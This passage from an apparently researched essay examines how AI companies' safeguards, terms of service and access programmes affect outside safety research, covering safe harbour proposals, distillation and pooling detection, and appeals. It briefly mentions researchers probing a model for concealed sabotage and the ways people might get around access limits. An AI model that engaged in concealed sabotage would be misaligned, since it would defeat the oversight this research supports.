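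Other safeguards interfere with experiments that nobody has flagged. To find out why a model made a decision, researchers often change one earlier message and rerun the conversation. For some accounts, Anthropic now returns an error if anything before a block of the model's reasoning has changed. A developer can choose to have the reasoning removed instead, but then the experiment changes both the message and the reasoning, so researchers can't separate their effects.

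许 reports that the restriction applies to API accounts opened after 31 August 2026. A new doctoral student may therefore be unable to repeat an experiment that her supervisor can still run. Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning also works only for the organisation that requested it, so replication is harder because a second laboratory can't continue the first one's saved conversation with the reasoning intact.

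Researchers can at least notice an error, but Fable 5 initially had some safeguards that users could not see, so anyone testing it then couldn't have known which results the safeguards had affected. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic said it had chosen invisible safeguards because it could aim them more narrowly and release the model sooner. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The same week, it made the safeguards visible by openly sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

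Researchers can attribute answers to the wrong model even when switching is visible. Developers can have refused requests sent automatically to another model, and later requests in that conversation may then go straight to that model for about an hour. Each response includes the name of the model that answered, but an evaluation script that saves only the text would lose that information.

### When the company chooses who studies it

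An AI company that runs a research programme decides who may examine its product and can see every question they ask. Both powers can affect the research even if the company has no bad intent. An applicant who depends on renewed access has a reason to choose a topic the company won't mind. Longpre and colleagues found that some researchers preferred less important or less provocative problems because they didn't know how companies would react.

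The terms of service sometimes made the preference explicit. After outsiders showed that Midjourney's model could reproduce copyrighted images, the company added penalties for such tests. Its terms warned users that if their deliberate infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Downloadable weights don't make a researcher fully independent either, since Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

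If a researcher sends 300 variations of a prompt about concealed sabotage, the company can guess her hypothesis long before she publishes. If it then fixes the fault, users benefit, but nobody can confirm her result unless the old version of the model stays available. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep access to a version after the company replaces it, which would also make it harder for developers to report only their best test runs.

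Defences against pooling add to this problem because a detector needs records of each account's queries, and a company that counts answers across laboratories has to know which ones work together. Anonymous credentials would hide who asked a question but not the question itself. A university or public body could run the interface and keep the logs, so that the company saw only totals, but it would then have to detect pooling itself.

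### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who do safety research in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts, and would restore those it had suspended by mistake.

The legal promise mainly concerns two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers getting around technical protections. The company would agree to treat research that follows its rules as authorised. In return, researchers would test only the permitted systems, avoid harming users, report faults promptly and usually keep them confidential for 90 days. The company could no longer be the sole judge of good faith, a role Anthropic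 and Meta held under their policies at the time.

The legal risk to researchers is uncertain. LawAI, which publishes commentary on AI law, thinks it very unlikely that distillation as the companies describe it could support a trade secret claim under current American law. It takes using false identities and getting around access limits more seriously, because these could support a claim under the computer fraud law. A researcher who loses her account and opens another under a colleague's name would be doing this kind of thing, even if her suspension was a mistake.

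After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope still somewhat unclear. The verification programmes of 2026 also do part of what they wanted by letting approved users do work that the safeguards would otherwise block. But the companies run those programmes themselves, and Anthropic can withdraw approval for its cybersecurity programme at its sole discretion, which is the arrangement the proposal was meant to replace.

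A safe harbour for good-faith researchers works better for chat access than for access to a model's internals. Longpre and colleagues rely on an argument first made about social media, that a safe harbour doesn't help malicious users because it protects only those who can justify their conduct afterwards. That argument makes sense if the penalty is a lawsuit, but if someone has already recovered part of a model's weights, a later finding of bad faith doesn't undo that. A company that exposes internals could therefore reasonably promise not to sue. It couldn't promise to leave an account running while its queries suggest extraction, but it could promise to decide quickly what to do about the account.

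### The companies' case

Security is the companies' main argument, and they have some evidence for it. 许 reports a test in which Anthropic trained models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and then had them repair faults in real software. The model trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4 per cent of the tasks, and the one trained on summaries solved 71.8 per cent. Anthropic also says that distillers are paying customers and that it gave up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning them away. That makes it less likely that the safeguards are merely a pretext for keeping critics out, though they can still do so by accident.

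Charnock and colleagues add that outside evaluators who test models for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They also take seriously the burden on staff, who have to set up the secure interface, draft the agreements and supervise the evaluators. The few employees with the right experience may be busy preparing the next release, which longer evaluations can delay.

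Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this with methods that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of every operation, and a single employee who coordinates each evaluation. They also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often invite outside assessments that no law requires. This argument is weak because a company that volunteers for a one-week test of a chat interface has shown only that it considers that test worthwhile. It might judge a year of access to activations very differently.

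### Appeals and shared vetting

Appeals address the errors that every detector makes. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They wanted each company to publish its criteria, answer appeals within a fixed time and explain its decisions, ideally with outsiders reviewing them.

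It is harder for a company to give reasons when it accuses a researcher of collusion. She can't answer a claim that her account "moves together" with eleven others unless she knows which accounts and queries the company means. But disclosing those details would expose other people's work and show real colluders what to avoid. An independent reviewer could examine the logs in confidence and ask her about the overlap. The explanation would often be simple, for instance that all twelve laboratories had downloaded the same test set.

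In the programme with 10,000 researchers, one run of the detector flagged about 109 people. At two hours per case, reviewing their appeals would take one person 218 hours, or more than five weeks of full-time work. The company could reduce the harm by letting a flagged researcher continue at a lower rate until the review ends. Twenty queries a day for two weeks would keep a small experiment going and add only 280 answers to those she already had. This would be safe only if each answer were small.

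Longpre and colleagues would prefer to settle most questions in advance, by letting trusted universities, public bodies or non-profits decide who gets access. They suggested trying this through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that gives researchers computing and other resources. The University of Michigan had already served as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Each partner would have its own API keys, approve its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse of the keys. The company could also set a shared limit across each partner's keys, though it would still have to account for pooling between partners.

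A partner would be responsible for everyone it admitted, so it might reject unusual projects or people it didn't know well. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also choose only a few partners and leave out its critics. They wanted the partners to include non-profits and institutions outside the United States, which might also help people whose own employer has no agreement with the company.

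Several companies could accept the same approval, so that a researcher would have to prove her identity and describe her laboratory's security only once. Charnock and colleagues expect common standards to shorten negotiations over evaluations similarly. But one mistaken rejection would then exclude her from every participating company. Shared approval would therefore need an appeals process, and each company would need to remain free to admit researchers who had been denied it.
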